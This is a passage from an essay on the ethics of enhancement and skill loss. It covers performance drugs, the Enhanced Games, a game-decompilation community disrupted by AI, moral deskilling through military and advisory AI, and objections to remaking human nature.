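Santoni de Sio and colleagues would also allow enhancers in surgery and aviation, and think that professionals might sometimes have a duty to take them. Their principle is that people who can easily and safely reduce the suffering of those who depend on them should do so. The duty arises only if there is no good alternative, so a tired surgeon who could hand over to a rested colleague need not take a pill. Refusing just because surgeons have never worked that way is a poor excuse, since doctors once resisted sterile technique too. Deeper moral or religious objections carry more weight, though a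 surgeon who has them might have to refer the patient to someone else. Santoni de Sio and colleagues accept that the evidence for existing drugs is too weak to support such a duty, so it is hypothetical for now.

### The same settings with AI

The method gives a clearer answer for AI in education than for drugs. Danaher, writing for the IEET, doubts that existing drugs defeat the point of education, given how they work. But if the point of an essay is to learn to build an argument, a student who hands in a chatbot's essay has skipped the activity, even if it is described only in broad terms. If a business course aims to teach students to produce a usable market report by any means, the same chatbot might be fine. Teachers who follow this approach would have to tell students what each assignment is for.

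The Sudoku player may ask an AI for the solution, since this harms nobody. But that leaves her with a completed grid and nothing to do, whereas with the drug she still had to solve the puzzle.

In medicine, patients having a colonoscopy want the doctor to find any growths and don't mind whether software helps, so the method allows the software and would require it if it clearly worked better. But the doctor will also have later patients, perhaps without the software. If the Polish study was right that doctors get worse at finding growths unaided after using the software, the goal of healing also gives them a reason to keep practising without it.

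Many medical examinations also serve as training. The activity is goal-directed for the patient, who needs a good result, but partly practice-oriented for trainees, who need to examine the patient themselves. A hospital can ease this conflict by having trainees work without AI on recorded examinations, where a mistake can't harm a patient.

The approach may also help explain why people praise enhanced performance less. In a related chapter, *Why Less Praise for Enhanced Performance?* (2016), Santoni de Sio and others argue that the usual explanations, such as cheating or a lack of authenticity, are incomplete. People may also withhold praise because they think the enhanced person was doing a different, less admirable activity. If so, an enhanced student should lose more praise than an enhanced surgeon. But people may instead be assuming that enhanced performers made less effort, which is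 how Lucas, Douglas and Faber explained their finding about moral enhancement. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to describe equally hard-working people in both kinds of activity and compare the praise they receive.

### Mixed activities and changing rules

Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that most activities have both an outside and an inside point. Their own work as academics, for example, both earns them a salary and satisfies their curiosity. They reply that one point usually dominates. Danaher objects that the dominant point may differ between participants. Some professional footballers dive and foul because they care mostly about winning, and some students care mostly about getting a good job. Saying that these people have misunderstood football or education requires a view about what those activities are for, which the exercise of mentally removing goals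 doesn't supply.

The category of outside goals also combines things that MacIntyre would separate. His external goods are things like money and status, which a doctor could get in another career. Healing is different, because a doctor who cares about healing people cares about medicine, and MacIntyre counts the excellence of what a practice produces as an internal good. This matters for science, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues class as goal-directed and MacIntyre counts as a practice. If a machine made every discovery and no scientist understood any of them, science would have reached its goal on Santoni de Sio and colleagues' view, but on MacIntyre's view physics would have lost much of what physicists value in it.

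The members of a practice also change its rules. In the late fifteenth century, chess players gave the queen the long-range moves it has today, which made the game much faster. Nobody now thinks this ruined chess. The change fits MacIntyre's view that the members of a living practice keep revising its standards. They can also be selective about which changes they accept. Danaher describes how golfers 150 years ago used wooden clubs and rubbery balls that lost their shape, while today they use titanium clubs and layered synthetic balls. Golf's authorities accepted most of these changes but banned club faces that are too springy.

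If running is described in enough detail, even a new pair of shoes makes it a different activity. Showing that an aid changes an activity is therefore easy and proves very little. The critic must also explain why the older version deserves protection. The case is stronger if the new version offers participants less, or if people who prefer the older version can no longer find it and so cannot simply ignore the new one. Chess players have kept the older version of their game. They study at home with computers that have long been able to beat any human, but tournaments forbid computers during games.

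### Doping and the spirit of sport

The World Anti-Doping Agency, which sets the drug rules for Olympic sport, can ban a substance or method that meets two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it may harm health, and it violates the "spirit of sport". The third criterion lets the agency ban a performance-enhancing drug even if it is harmless. The agency explains this spirit with a long list of values, including courage, dedication, fair play and respect for rules.

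The World Anti-Doping Agency's list of values that make up the "spirit of sport" is too broad to settle hard cases. Some athletes sleep in tents that mimic the thin air of high altitude so that their bodies produce more red blood cells. In 2006 an ethics panel told the agency that this violated the spirit of sport, but the agency decided not to ban the tents, although it bans injections of EPO, a hormone that has much the same effect.

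Savulescu and two colleagues used this comparison in 2004 to argue that sport should allow performance-enhancing drugs within safe limits. They pointed to the Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, who won Olympic gold medals with a rare mutation that gave him far more red blood cells than normal. They saw no reason why sport should reward that advantage and punish an athlete who got it from a drug. Santoni de Sio and colleagues find this case convincing and stress that nobody has to accept the ancient Greek view that sport should measure only natural talent and strength. They also stress that, since nobody can rid professional sport of drugs, doctors could protect athletes better if drug use were open and regulated.

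The claim about health is weaker than it looks, because athletes who would secretly break a ban could also secretly exceed a safe dose for the same reason. Officials can directly measure some dangers, such as blood that is too thick, but not all.

The claim about the nature of sport is persuasive for EPO, because a cyclist who takes it still has to train, plan the race and endure the climb. It is less persuasive when a drug supplies the ability that the sport is meant to test. Beta blockers, which slow the heart and steady the hands, would do little for a marathon runner, but keeping a steady hand under pressure is a large part of archery. The agency bans them only in certain sports, including archery. Santoni de Sio and colleagues' approach supports this kind of rule, which depends on the activity as well as the drug.

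### The Enhanced Games

An event that allowed doping took place in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026. Muller (2026) reports in *Enhanced Games* that 42 athletes took part and that, according to the organisers, 38 of them had taken banned substances under medical supervision over eight weeks. Winners received $250,000, and anyone who beat a world record received another $1 million. The founder, Aron D'Souza, presented enhancement as a matter of individual freedom and promised to redefine human limits.

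The results were modest. Only one athlete in 22 events beat a world record. Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record, but he was wearing a "supersuit" that the Olympics don't allow. He had swum a similar time in a demonstration the year before, according to an assessment from Bangor University (2026). Three of the winners said they had not taken performance-enhancing drugs, including Fred Kerley, who won the men's 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, much slower than his personal best of 9.76.

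This doesn't show that the drugs are ineffective. The field was small, the athletes had only eight weeks, and drug use wasn't randomized. The clean entrants included Kerley, a former world champion, so they weren't a fair comparison group.

The Bangor assessment concludes that the spectacle wasn't good enough to justify the risk to athletes. By that standard, a night of broken records might have vindicated the organisers. The objection about practices depends instead on whether swimmers and sprinters could still find in the enhanced version of their sport what they valued in the old one, whatever the results.

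Swimmers who take performance-enhancing drugs are probably still doing largely the same activity. Ben Proud, an Olympic silver medallist who had taken several substances, missed the record in the 50 metres butterfly, and a million-dollar bonus, by 0.05 seconds. He called it frustrating to be "so agonizingly close", as any swimmer might have. Frodyma (2026) reports in *Ariarne Titmus on Enhanced Games* that Titmus, an Australian Olympic champion, joked that the athletes might as well "put fins on". Fins would make swimming a different sport, but a swimmer on testosterone still uses the same strokes as before. A performance-enhancing swimsuit is closer to fins than the drugs are, because it helps the body through the water directly.

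The purpose of the Games is a better reason to doubt that they are a practice. The company behind them sells many of the same substances to the public. McDonald's *Sport or circus?* reports that the company's website lists its products before its athletes. In a press release two weeks after the event, Enhanced (2026) credited the Games with driving growth in its consumer business. Blacker (2026), in *Behind All The Narcissism And Histrionics*, complained that the Games "weren't really about sport". MacIntyre warned that the institutions that run practices need money and status, and can corrupt the practices by pursuing them. This warning fits the company well, but it also fits much ordinary professional sport, and it would apply equally if the company had given its athletes no drugs and used them to sell shoes.

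People who dislike enhanced sport also still have the older kind. The organisers were open about the doping, the sporting authorities refuse to recognise the record, and athletes who want to compete under the old rules still can. The argument from the nature of activities may therefore justify keeping drugs out of the Olympics, but it gives little reason to close down a separate event. The case for doing that has to rest on the danger to the athletes or the effect on the public of advertising such drugs.

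### A hobby that AI overran

The older version of the practice was harder to keep separate in the case of decomp.dev, a website for people who decompile video games. Decompiling a game means working backwards from the finished program to source code that people can read. In the strictest form, called matching decompilation, the reconstructed code must compile to exactly the same machine code as the original. This used to take several volunteers years for a game of moderate size. The site, which opened in 2024, listed the projects and how much of each game the volunteers had completed.

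On 15 October 2026 the site's founder, who uses the name Encounter, announced that it was closing because "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported the announcement under a headline that blamed AI for making the work too easy. Encounter complained more specifically that people had copied unfinished projects, which were open for anyone to use, and "finished" them with AI without contributing to the originals. Others had taken code that volunteers were still reconstructing and raced to release barely working PC versions. Encounter wrote that the progress figures, which had kept people motivated when every fraction of a percent took human effort, had become "a hollow numbers game".

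Encounter doesn't oppose AI itself, and thinks it can make decompilation much faster if people guide it and review the code. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, Encounter closed decomp.dev's main index and stopped accepting new projects, but kept the pages of existing ones. Encounter runs the site alone, and had neither the energy nor the wish to impose a standard for good decompilation on hundreds of projects.

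People decompile games for different reasons. Speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, study the code to find useful glitches. Archivists want to recover code that might otherwise be lost, and some people just enjoy the challenge. Encounter says the main purpose was always research. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that Encounter objects to people now using the word for quick PC versions whose makers don't understand how the code works. A player who only wants to run an old game on a new computer has lost nothing, but someone who wanted to work out with others how the game was made has lost company, and perhaps also the sense that the work is needed.

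The volunteers could still decompile by hand, so this was not deskilling in the usual sense. They lost a shared public record in which progress reliably meant that somebody had worked something out. The openness of the projects made this hard to protect. Olympic officials can test athletes for drugs and exclude those who fail, but Encounter could no longer keep track of which projects people led and which ones AI did. This is a small case of a wider difficulty in trusting that a person made something.

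Other hobbyists had better experiences. In *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days*, Lewis (2026) describes using AI agents to decompile *Snowboard Kids*. The sequel, which Lewis decompiled first, had taken 596 days. Lewis warns against giving AI all the credit, since the first game has fewer functions (2,145 against 2,995) and Lewis had gained nearly two years of experience on the sequel. A team relying on human expertise decompiled another game, *Pilotwings 64*, in 74 days. Community experts had to step in on about 4.8% of the changes that produced matching code, and Lewis says no amount of AI could have replaced them. The agents recorded the quirks they found in the original compiler, the program that turned the game's source code into machine code, in a public file. This looks much more like a practice adopting a new tool than one in decline.

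For some people, the activity has become a different one. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, spent three months having AI agents decompile a first-person shooter, with help from other hobbyists, and then wrote more about organising the agents than about decompiling. Heumann still wanted to do the work well, aiming for a stable and accurate copy of the whole game instead of a quick demonstration. Directing agents may have internal goods of its own, but they differ from those of reading machine code line by line, and people who loved reading the code may not enjoy directing agents.

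Lewis's success doesn't refute Encounter's account, because Lewis learned the craft before AI could do most of it and worked with people who had learned it too. But Encounter's account is one person's view of a community, and even Encounter says the recent attention brought in some sincere contributors. The two accounts suggest that the damage came more from people using AI to bypass a project than from people using it within one. A team can ask contributors to explain how their code works before accepting it, but that rule doesn't stop a stranger from copying an open project and finishing it elsewhere. To prevent that, the team would have to give up the openness that let people learn from one another.

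## Moral skill and practical judgment

Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, uses "moral deskilling" to mean losing the learned abilities people need to see what a situation morally requires and to act on it. This would be much worse than volunteers losing a hobby to AI, since they can take up another one. The worry is mainly about tools that do part of the judging. Software that picks a military target has already made part of the decision, whereas a drug that calmed someone's temper would still leave them to decide what to do.

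A story from Afghanistan in 2004 illustrates these abilities. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, retells it from a book by Paul Scharre, who was then a US Army Ranger. Villagers had spotted Scharre's sniper team, and a girl of five or six came up the trail with some goats, acting as a lookout for Taliban fighters. This made her a lawful target under the laws of war. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her, even when they discussed the failed mission afterwards. They knew the rules and understood that the rules didn't settle what they should do.

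### How people learn to judge well

Vallor's argument starts from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to work out what a particular situation calls for. Honest people, for example, don't just want to tell the truth. They also know whom to tell, when, and how much to say. The argument has four steps:

1. A virtuous character requires practical wisdom.
2. Practical wisdom rests on moral skills, such as noticing what matters in a situation.
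3. People learn moral skills only by practising them repeatedly in the right conditions.
4. Some technologies take away the occasions for practice.

Therefore these technologies may leave people less able to become virtuous.

Virtue requires more than moral skill. Aristotle held that virtuous people know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a firm character. A swindler may read other people's feelings very well and still be a bad person. But someone who means well and lacks the skill will often do harm, for instance by telling a grieving friend an unwelcome truth on the day of the funeral.

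The right conditions for practice include good examples to follow, some wish to do well and enough real occasions to try. Vallor doubts that classrooms or simulators can replace real occasions, because nobody has to live with the consequences of a mistake made in a simulator.

In an earlier paper, *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) argues that losing moral skills would matter even if machines chose as well as people do. She says many people would be sorry if nobody could make beautiful objects any more, even if machines made plenty of them, and she thinks moral skills are far more valuable than craft skills.

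### Weapons, social media and care robots

Vallor's most detailed example is automated weapons. Armed forces often promise to keep a human "on the loop", meaning that a person supervises the weapon and can veto its choices. On some systems, the supervisor has only a fraction of a second to do so, and one person may eventually have to watch dozens or hundreds of machines. To overrule a weapon well, a supervisor needs to have made many similar decisions about when force is justified, but this job gives them little practice in making them.

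The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually fight more ethically than soldiers because they don't feel fear or a desire for revenge. Vallor accepts that a fall in civilian deaths would have to count in any moral assessment. If a weapon killed half as many civilians, it is hard to see why soldiers' moral development should outweigh the lives saved. Vallor's better reply is that someone still has to apply the rules of engagement to unforeseen cases, and it may be that no one in the chain of command knows how.

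Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, expects that if autonomous weapons make soldiers slack off, their ethics will weaken gradually, because soldiers learn much of military ethics through repetition on the job.

Vallor also gives the example of new media. The philosopher Ess (2025) summarises research from 2010 in which Vallor argued that the design of social media threatens patience, perseverance and empathy. People usually have to stay and listen when a friend sitting with them struggles to explain what is wrong, but online they can close the app. Similar alarms have proved false before, however. Vallor recalls that in the 1920s some feared the telephone would isolate people and unravel their capacity for moral interaction.

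Care robots could help or harm a carer's moral skill, depending on how much of the care they take over. A man who looks after his elderly mother may gradually learn to tell when she is frightened or ashamed and doesn't want to say so. If a robot did all the caring, he would have few chances to learn this, but if it only lifted her in and out of the bath, he might have more patience for the rest of her care.

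Vallor therefore also allows for moral upskilling. An AI system could highlight morally important features of a battlefield for soldiers, or show them how their habits compare with military standards of restraint. Vallor would limit automated warfare to situations where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, so that soldiers still get enough practice elsewhere. She calls the likely outcome ambiguous but thinks market and cultural forces don't currently favour the better possibilities.

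### Whether morality is a skill

Aristotle compared virtue to skill but denied that virtue is a skill. *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy* (Dougherty 2020) lists seven standard objections to treating it as one. For example, a tennis player who hits the ball into the net on purpose is no less skilled, but a person who is cruel on purpose is less virtuous. People can also use a skill for bad ends, or not use it at all.

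Dougherty replies that the comparison should be with a good doctor, not with someone who is merely good at medicine. A doctor who deliberately gives the wrong treatment is a bad doctor, however much medicine they know.

These objections do little to weaken Vallor's argument, since she claims only that virtue requires moral skill. But they do point to a different danger, that soldiers who hand over their decisions might keep the ability to judge but stop caring about the outcome. More practice in judging might not make them care again.

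A more serious difficulty is that people often can't tell whether they have acted well. According to Shepherd's *Practical structure and moral skill*, people become highly skilled when they have a clear goal, want to improve, get feedback and can try again many times. A basketball player sees at once whether the ball went in, but a manager who dismisses an employee may never find out whether the dismissal was fair. Colleagues may approve, but they may share the manager's prejudices. People also tend to judge their decisions by their own standards, so someone with bad standards may be pleased with a bad decision.

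People have no agreed way to tell who is right in hard moral cases. Easy cases leave much less doubt, and Shepherd thinks most adults have basic moral competence, meaning that they can usually tell right from wrong and do what is right. But he argues that nobody could become highly skilled across the whole of life, because it contains too many different kinds of situation. People can become morally skilled in a particular role, though even then they will often fail, because moral problems don't stay within one role.

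If Shepherd is right, Vallor's argument is weaker for morality in general, because where feedback is so poor that years of practice teach people little, a machine that takes away the practice does little harm. The argument is stronger for particular roles, such as nursing. A nurse sees many frightened patients and can often tell whether a few words have calmed them. A hospital that gave those conversations to a chatbot could well end up with nurses who were worse at them. Shepherd also thinks that moral skill transfers poorly between very different settings, and that a morally skilled professor would start nearly from scratch on a battlefield, so nurses couldn't simply make up for the lost practice at home.

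### Doing right on someone else's advice

Suppose a manager discovers that a colleague has been overclaiming small expenses. She asks a chatbot what to do, and it tells her to speak to him privately before reporting him. She does, and this is the right thing to do, but she doesn't know why it is right. By Aristotle's standard she hasn't acted virtuously, because she lacks the relevant knowledge. She also can't explain her decision to the colleague, and may get the next case wrong if it differs in some important detail.

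Acting on advice isn't always worse than relying on one's own understanding, though. Someone who knows they are too angry to be fair may be wise to do what a calm friend suggests. Everyone also starts by following other people, and Vallor herself says learners need a virtuous person to guide them at first. Following advice becomes a problem when people do it permanently and never learn to see the reasons for themselves.

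Whether help from AI is a problem also depends on what the person affected needs. Patients who need a fair decision about treatment may not care whether the doctor worked it out alone. But someone who is owed an apology wants the other person to understand what they did wrong, so an apology that a chatbot dictated is worth much less.

### Whether institutions are the greater danger

Hovd, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), thinks Vallor looks for moral deskilling in the wrong place. In his view, her argument works only if military virtue is a distinct kind of virtue that people can learn only in war. That would make civilian control of the armed forces hard to justify, since civilians couldn't judge what soldiers do. It would also make it hard to explain how soldiers become virtuous, since most see too little combat to form habits from it.

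Hovd's main example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot whom Vallor also admires. On 16 March 1968, US soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people at My Lai and a neighbouring hamlet in Vietnam. When Thompson realised what was happening, he landed his helicopter between fleeing civilians and the advancing troops. Hovd points out that Thompson had grown up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and had been a boy scout and an active churchgoer. His courage probably owed much to his life before the army.

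This is a good reason to doubt that people learn military virtue only in war. But Vallor's argument would still work if decent people needed practice to apply their decency to unfamiliar and frightening situations, as Shepherd's account suggests. Thompson was also there and could see the massacre, whereas an equally decent supervisor with a fraction of a second to veto a strike might never find out what was happening.

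Hovd's own account of moral deskilling is about such changes in people's surroundings. He compares them to rule changes in basketball. In 1951 and again in 1964, the NBA widened the lane in front of the basket, which reduced the advantage of very tall players such as George Mikan and Wilt Chamberlain. The players were as tall and as well trained as before, but their abilities counted for less.

Hovd argues that drones similarly changed what the US armed forces could do. Drones made air strikes cheaper and removed the risk to pilots, so the government could carry out many more of them. An official defended the strikes by saying that the United States had used aircraft to kill enemy leaders since the Second World War. Hovd replies that this defence ignores scale. Even if each strike is proportionate, a campaign that keeps armed drones over a region for years may terrorise everyone who lives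 there. No drone operator sees enough of the campaign to notice this. Hovd therefore thinks moral deskilling is most likely among military leaders, who are responsible for the whole campaign.

"Deskilling" may not be the right word for this, since the leaders may never have been able to judge such a campaign. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, also questions whether the concept suits autonomous weapons. Better training for operators wouldn't solve the problem Hovd has identified. Someone would have to track the total effect of the strikes and have the authority to stop them.

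Hovd goes too far, however, in suggesting that moving ethical knowledge from professionals into technology and procedures is largely unproblematic. Procedures work best for cases that someone has foreseen. The laws of war allowed Scharre's team to shoot the girl with the goats, but the soldiers spared her because they could see that shooting her would be wrong. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* argues that whether AI-based training supports or replaces judgment depends both on how it affects individuals' moral abilities and on how institutions come to define virtue.

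### Saving judgment for harder cases

Delegation might also protect judgment. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, discuss systems that don't show users how they reach their results. They suggest that people think of judgment as a limited resource that tiredness, stress and too many decisions use up and rest restores.

In the main example, a commander faces an enemy that is massing its forces. She can handle the decisions for now, but not if the enemy also opens a second front or begins sabotage behind her lines. In that case, she could let an autonomous system shoot down incoming missiles and drones so that she can focus on other decisions.

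Wood and Rebera recommend leaving an opaque system switched off unless the user would otherwise run out of judgment before making all the important decisions. They imagine the user's remaining judgment as a meter that runs from 100 down to 0. A commander who has delegated something should end the day close to 0, and if she has plenty left, she delegated too much.

The rule would keep people in practice much of the time, but a commander who ends every day near 0 has nothing left for a night attack. Tired people also often misjudge how tired they are. The rule may give people the wrong kind of practice, too. The commander would make decisions herself on quiet days and hand some over on hard ones, so she might never learn to make them under pressure. If the system failed during an attack, she would be in much the same position as Bainbridge's plant operators, who had to take over when they were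 least prepared.

Wood and Rebera also admit that if one system always saves the most effort, people will always delegate its task first, and their skill at that task may decay. They know of no sure way to prevent this. They hope that people who reflect honestly on their abilities will notice the decline, and that technical skills will give way to "humanistic" ones such as self-knowledge. But if the task people delegate first is a moral one, such as deciding which refugees to interview first, a humanistic skill is at risk.

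### Advisers that give verdicts and advisers that ask questions

Many people who use AI for moral decisions will want advice and will make the final choice themselves. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) considers an extreme case, an artificial moral agent that could choose its own ethical standards and apply them in new situations without human help. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman have warned that AI may erode practical wisdom by gradually taking over everyday judgment. Yang replies that even artificial moral agents need not do this.

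Yang argues that such machines couldn't be morally responsible. Without feelings such as shame and compassion, they wouldn't fully grasp why their choices matter, and punishing them would do nothing for their victims. People would therefore remain responsible for the decisions, which would give them a strong reason to keep thinking. Using a distinction from the philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku, Yang says people should heed the machine by considering its opinion carefully, but should not defer to it by giving up their own judgment.

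Yang thinks this kind of cooperation could even improve people's judgment. A hospital committee that decides who gets a donated organ could have an AI collect the medical data, estimate each patient's chances and find similar past cases. This would give its members more time to discuss how to weigh a longer life against a better one. Whenever they disagreed with the AI, they would have to examine its reasoning and their own.

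The weak point is the claim that responsibility keeps people thinking. The Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study were responsible for their patients, and they may still have become less careful. Earp and colleagues' finding that people blame an author no less for using AI supports Yang's view that users remain accountable, but blame comes only after the harm. Collecting the facts can also be part of moral judgment. A committee member who reads the records might notice that a patient missed appointments because she couldn't afford the bus fare, while a summary might include only her poor attendance. Yang accepts that routine work has some value as practice, but answers that schools can limit children's reliance on AI. Yang adds that adults can always go back to doing the work themselves, but they will do so only if they notice that they are getting worse.

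Yang also uses a calculation to argue that people should keep the final say. If a machine is right 95% of the time on each judgment, it will get all the judgments right in a decision that involves five of them only about 77% of the time, and in one that involves ten, less than 60% of the time. But the same arithmetic applies to people, and someone who is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. The calculation is therefore a reason to check decisions at each stage, whether a person or a machine makes them.

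Yang's committee might use an adviser that gives verdicts or one that asks questions, like the Socratic AI that Gordon and colleagues discuss as a moral enhancer. If the manager asked about the colleague's expenses, an adviser that gives verdicts would tell her to speak to him first. A Socratic adviser might ask what she would want in his place and whether he could have misunderstood the rules. She would then have to find the answer herself, and would be more likely to understand it.

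The closest evidence comes from the Turkish mathematics pupils, who learned about as much with a chatbot that gave hints as with no chatbot. By analogy, a Socratic assistant might avoid moral deskilling without making anyone wiser than ordinary reflection would. The analogy is loose, because the pupils' problems had correct answers and teachers had helped prepare the hints. An assistant that asks moral questions can steer people through its choice of questions as surely as by giving a verdict, and less openly. A manager whose assistant asks only about the cost to the company will probably reach a different decision from one whose assistant asks about the colleague's family.

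A Socratic assistant is also too slow for emergencies, and it trains only part of moral skill. Shepherd points out that skilled people often can't put what they do into words, which is why moral skill differs from the ability to give good advice. Someone who doesn't notice that a friend is upset won't think to ask the assistant about it.

An AI that gives moral verdicts can do less harm to people's moral skill if they consult it after deciding for themselves. Committee members who first write down their own decision and reasons get the practice and can still use the AI's verdict to catch a mistake. They lose most of the practice if they see the verdict first and only look for objections.

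### Practice through ritual

*Rituals and Machines* (Wong, 2019) offers a Confucian answer to Vallor. It draws on the philosopher Nancy Snow, who distinguishes three accounts of how people acquire virtue: an everyday "folk" account, an account based on skill and expertise, and a Confucian one. In Confucian ethics, people form their character partly through rituals, or *li*, which include everyday courtesies as well as solemn ceremonies. Wong argues that we should respond to moral deskilling by "ritualizing" machines, so that people's dealings with them also help form character.

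For example, a hospital might require doctors to visit the patient and each state a reason aloud before accepting a system's recommendation to end treatment. This would keep an occasion for moral attention that the system might otherwise remove. It would also partly avoid Shepherd's problem about feedback, since people can usually tell whether they have carried out a ritual properly even when they can't tell whether they made the right decision. But rituals can become empty. Most people click "I agree" without reading the terms, and busy doctors might come to treat the visit the same way. A ritual also gives little guidance in new situations.

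### What it would take to measure moral deskilling

Vallor says that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question whose answer depends on how people use it. Vallor, Hovd, Yang, and Wood and Rebera all argue from theory, examples and what happens to other skills, and none of them measured people's moral skill before and after they used a machine. A project at the Australian National University set out to combine philosophy, social psychology and computer science to find out whether automating moral decisions diminishes moral skill.

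A direct test could resemble the experiments on mathematics and programming. Researchers might randomly assign trainee nurses to work for several months with an AI that gives verdicts, one that asks questions, or neither. All the nurses would then handle difficult conversations without help. Actors could play the patients so that every nurse faced the same situations.

Scoring the results would be harder than marking a mathematics exam. Researchers could avoid some disputes by recording what the nurses noticed, such as whether they realised that a patient was agreeing to surgery only to please her family. They could also choose cases where nearly everyone agrees on the right response. But such cases would mostly test basic moral competence, and a nurse could lose a good deal of skill at harder cases without scoring any worse.

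## Human nature and the acceptance of limits

Suppose a safe genetic change gave children much better memories and did no harm to their skills, achievements, schools or moral judgment. Some critics would still object, because they think people should not remake human nature. They may mean any of three things:

- Human nature is valuable in itself, so changing it may destroy something good.
- Morality or human rights depend on human nature, so changing it may undermine them.
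- The wish to master human nature is a bad attitude, even when the results are good.

These claims need separate arguments. Someone could find most of human nature a nuisance and still believe that equal rights depend on our sharing it. Someone else could welcome a particular change but dislike the attitude of the people who want it.

### Whether human nature is worth keeping

In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the US President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by Leon Kass, asked when human nature can guide decisions about enhancement. The council thought people should respect what nature gives them, but nature also gives them smallpox, malaria and cancer, so respect alone can't show them which gifts to accept, which to improve by training and which to fight. It concluded that human nature can guide us only if something in it is precious for a reason beyond our having received it. It suggested, among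 other things, natural procreation, the human life cycle, erotic longing, and the ways people live together as parents and children, teachers and learners, lovers and friends.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama wanted to protect much more. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he defined human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of our species that come from genes rather than the environment. He thought our good traits are tied to our bad ones. In a later article, for example, he argued that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love.

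The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied that human nature contains bad traits as well as good ones, so we cannot decide which to keep by appealing to human nature alone. Hostility to outsiders may be as natural as sympathy for a crying child. We need a standard of what is good to prefer sympathy, and we can apply that standard directly to any proposed change. Fukuyama may be right that some traits are hard to separate, but that is a reason to study each change carefully rather than leave everything as it is.

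Buchanan's reply defeats the claim that human nature is worth keeping just because it is ours. The council had already conceded nearly as much. But the reply doesn't show that the particular things on the council's list lack value. Someone who wants to protect parental love can argue that it is good, as perfectionists argue that reasoning is good, without making any claim about human nature as a whole.

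The council also worried that drugs change people without their taking part or understanding why. People who practise facing what frightens them can see how this helps them cope with fear, but in the council's words, "A drug that induces fearlessness does not produce courage." The council allowed that a drug to steady a surgeon's hands is different, because the drug isn't the source of the surgeon's skill.

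This argument is persuasive for courage, which partly consists in understanding what is worth a risk, but less so for alertness. A good night's sleep also makes people more alert without their understanding how, and nobody thinks less of the work they do the next morning.

### Whether rights depend on human nature

Fukuyama also argued that equal rights rest on a shared human essence, which he called Factor X. This is what remains of a person once we set aside accidental traits such as skin colour, wealth and talent. He thought it combined reason, emotion, language and other capacities, and he feared that genetic engineering could divide humanity into groups that no longer shared it. A stronger group might then see no reason to treat a weaker one as equals.

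But people already differ greatly in intelligence and strength, and we don't think cleverer people have more rights. If rights depend on a capacity that nearly everyone has, such as being able to reason or to suffer, then unenhanced people would keep their rights however far others surpassed them. Enhanced people might still refuse to respect those rights, which would be a serious political danger, but unenhanced people would still have them.

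Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), argued that morality depends on human nature in another way, because people can deal with one another as equals only if each can see themselves as the author of their own life. Parents who choose a child's genes build their own intentions into the child's body. Grown children can dispute their upbringing and partly throw it off, but they can't do the same with their genes. Children whose genes were chosen may feel that they are partly someone else's work, and they can never stand in the same relation to their parents as their parents do to them. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can presume that the child would agree to it.

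Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, rejects a similar argument about children's autonomy. No child chooses their own genes, whether or not their parents chose them. He adds that an argument about children cannot explain what would be wrong with adults enhancing themselves.

Habermas can reply that a child born of the genetic lottery has nobody's intentions to live up to. But parents can burden a child with their intentions without choosing the child's genes. The President's Council imagined musicians who select a child with genes for perfect pitch. If that child feels obliged to become a violinist, the pressure probably comes from what the parents say and expect. A child whose parents falsely claimed to have chosen the genes would feel the same pressure. Habermas's argument is therefore a good reason for parents not to choose traits that suit one career, but it is weaker against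 choosing a trait like a good memory, which is useful in almost any life.

### Sandel's argument from giftedness

Sandel's own objection is mainly about attitudes. Despite his remark about admiring the pharmacist, he doesn't think the main problem with enhancement is that it replaces effort. He points out that we admire baseball players like Joe DiMaggio, who made the game look effortless, as well as those who succeeded by grit. In an earlier paper, *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, he imagines altering chickens so that they no longer want to roam and are content in small cages. The chickens would suffer less, and no human effort would lose its value, yet many people would find this disturbing. Sandel thinks it would disturb them because it treats life as something for us to master without limit.

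He calls this attitude hyperagency, the ambition to remake nature, including our own, to serve our purposes. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Can the Giftedness Argument be Salvaged?* (2013), a blog post by Danaher, defines the word more exactly, as a state in which virtually every aspect of a person's life and nature is open to choice. What Sandel fears losing is an appreciation of giftedness, the fact that our talents are not wholly our own doing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

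1. Enhancement brings more of what people are under human control.
2. As this control grows, people stop seeing their talents as gifts.
3. Seeing talents as gifts sustains humility, limits responsibility and supports solidarity.

Therefore enhancement weakens humility, solidarity and the limits on responsibility.

Sandel thinks parents learn humility because they care deeply about children they didn't choose. He borrows the theologian William F. May's phrase "openness to the unbidden", meaning a readiness to accept what we didn't ask for. Parents who got used to choosing a child's traits would have less need of this openness, and might become less tolerant of surprises elsewhere in life.

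People would be responsible for more because they would have more to choose. A coach can now blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, but one day might blame him for being too short. Sandel reports that players on some sports teams already criticised teammates for "playing naked", which meant playing without stimulants.

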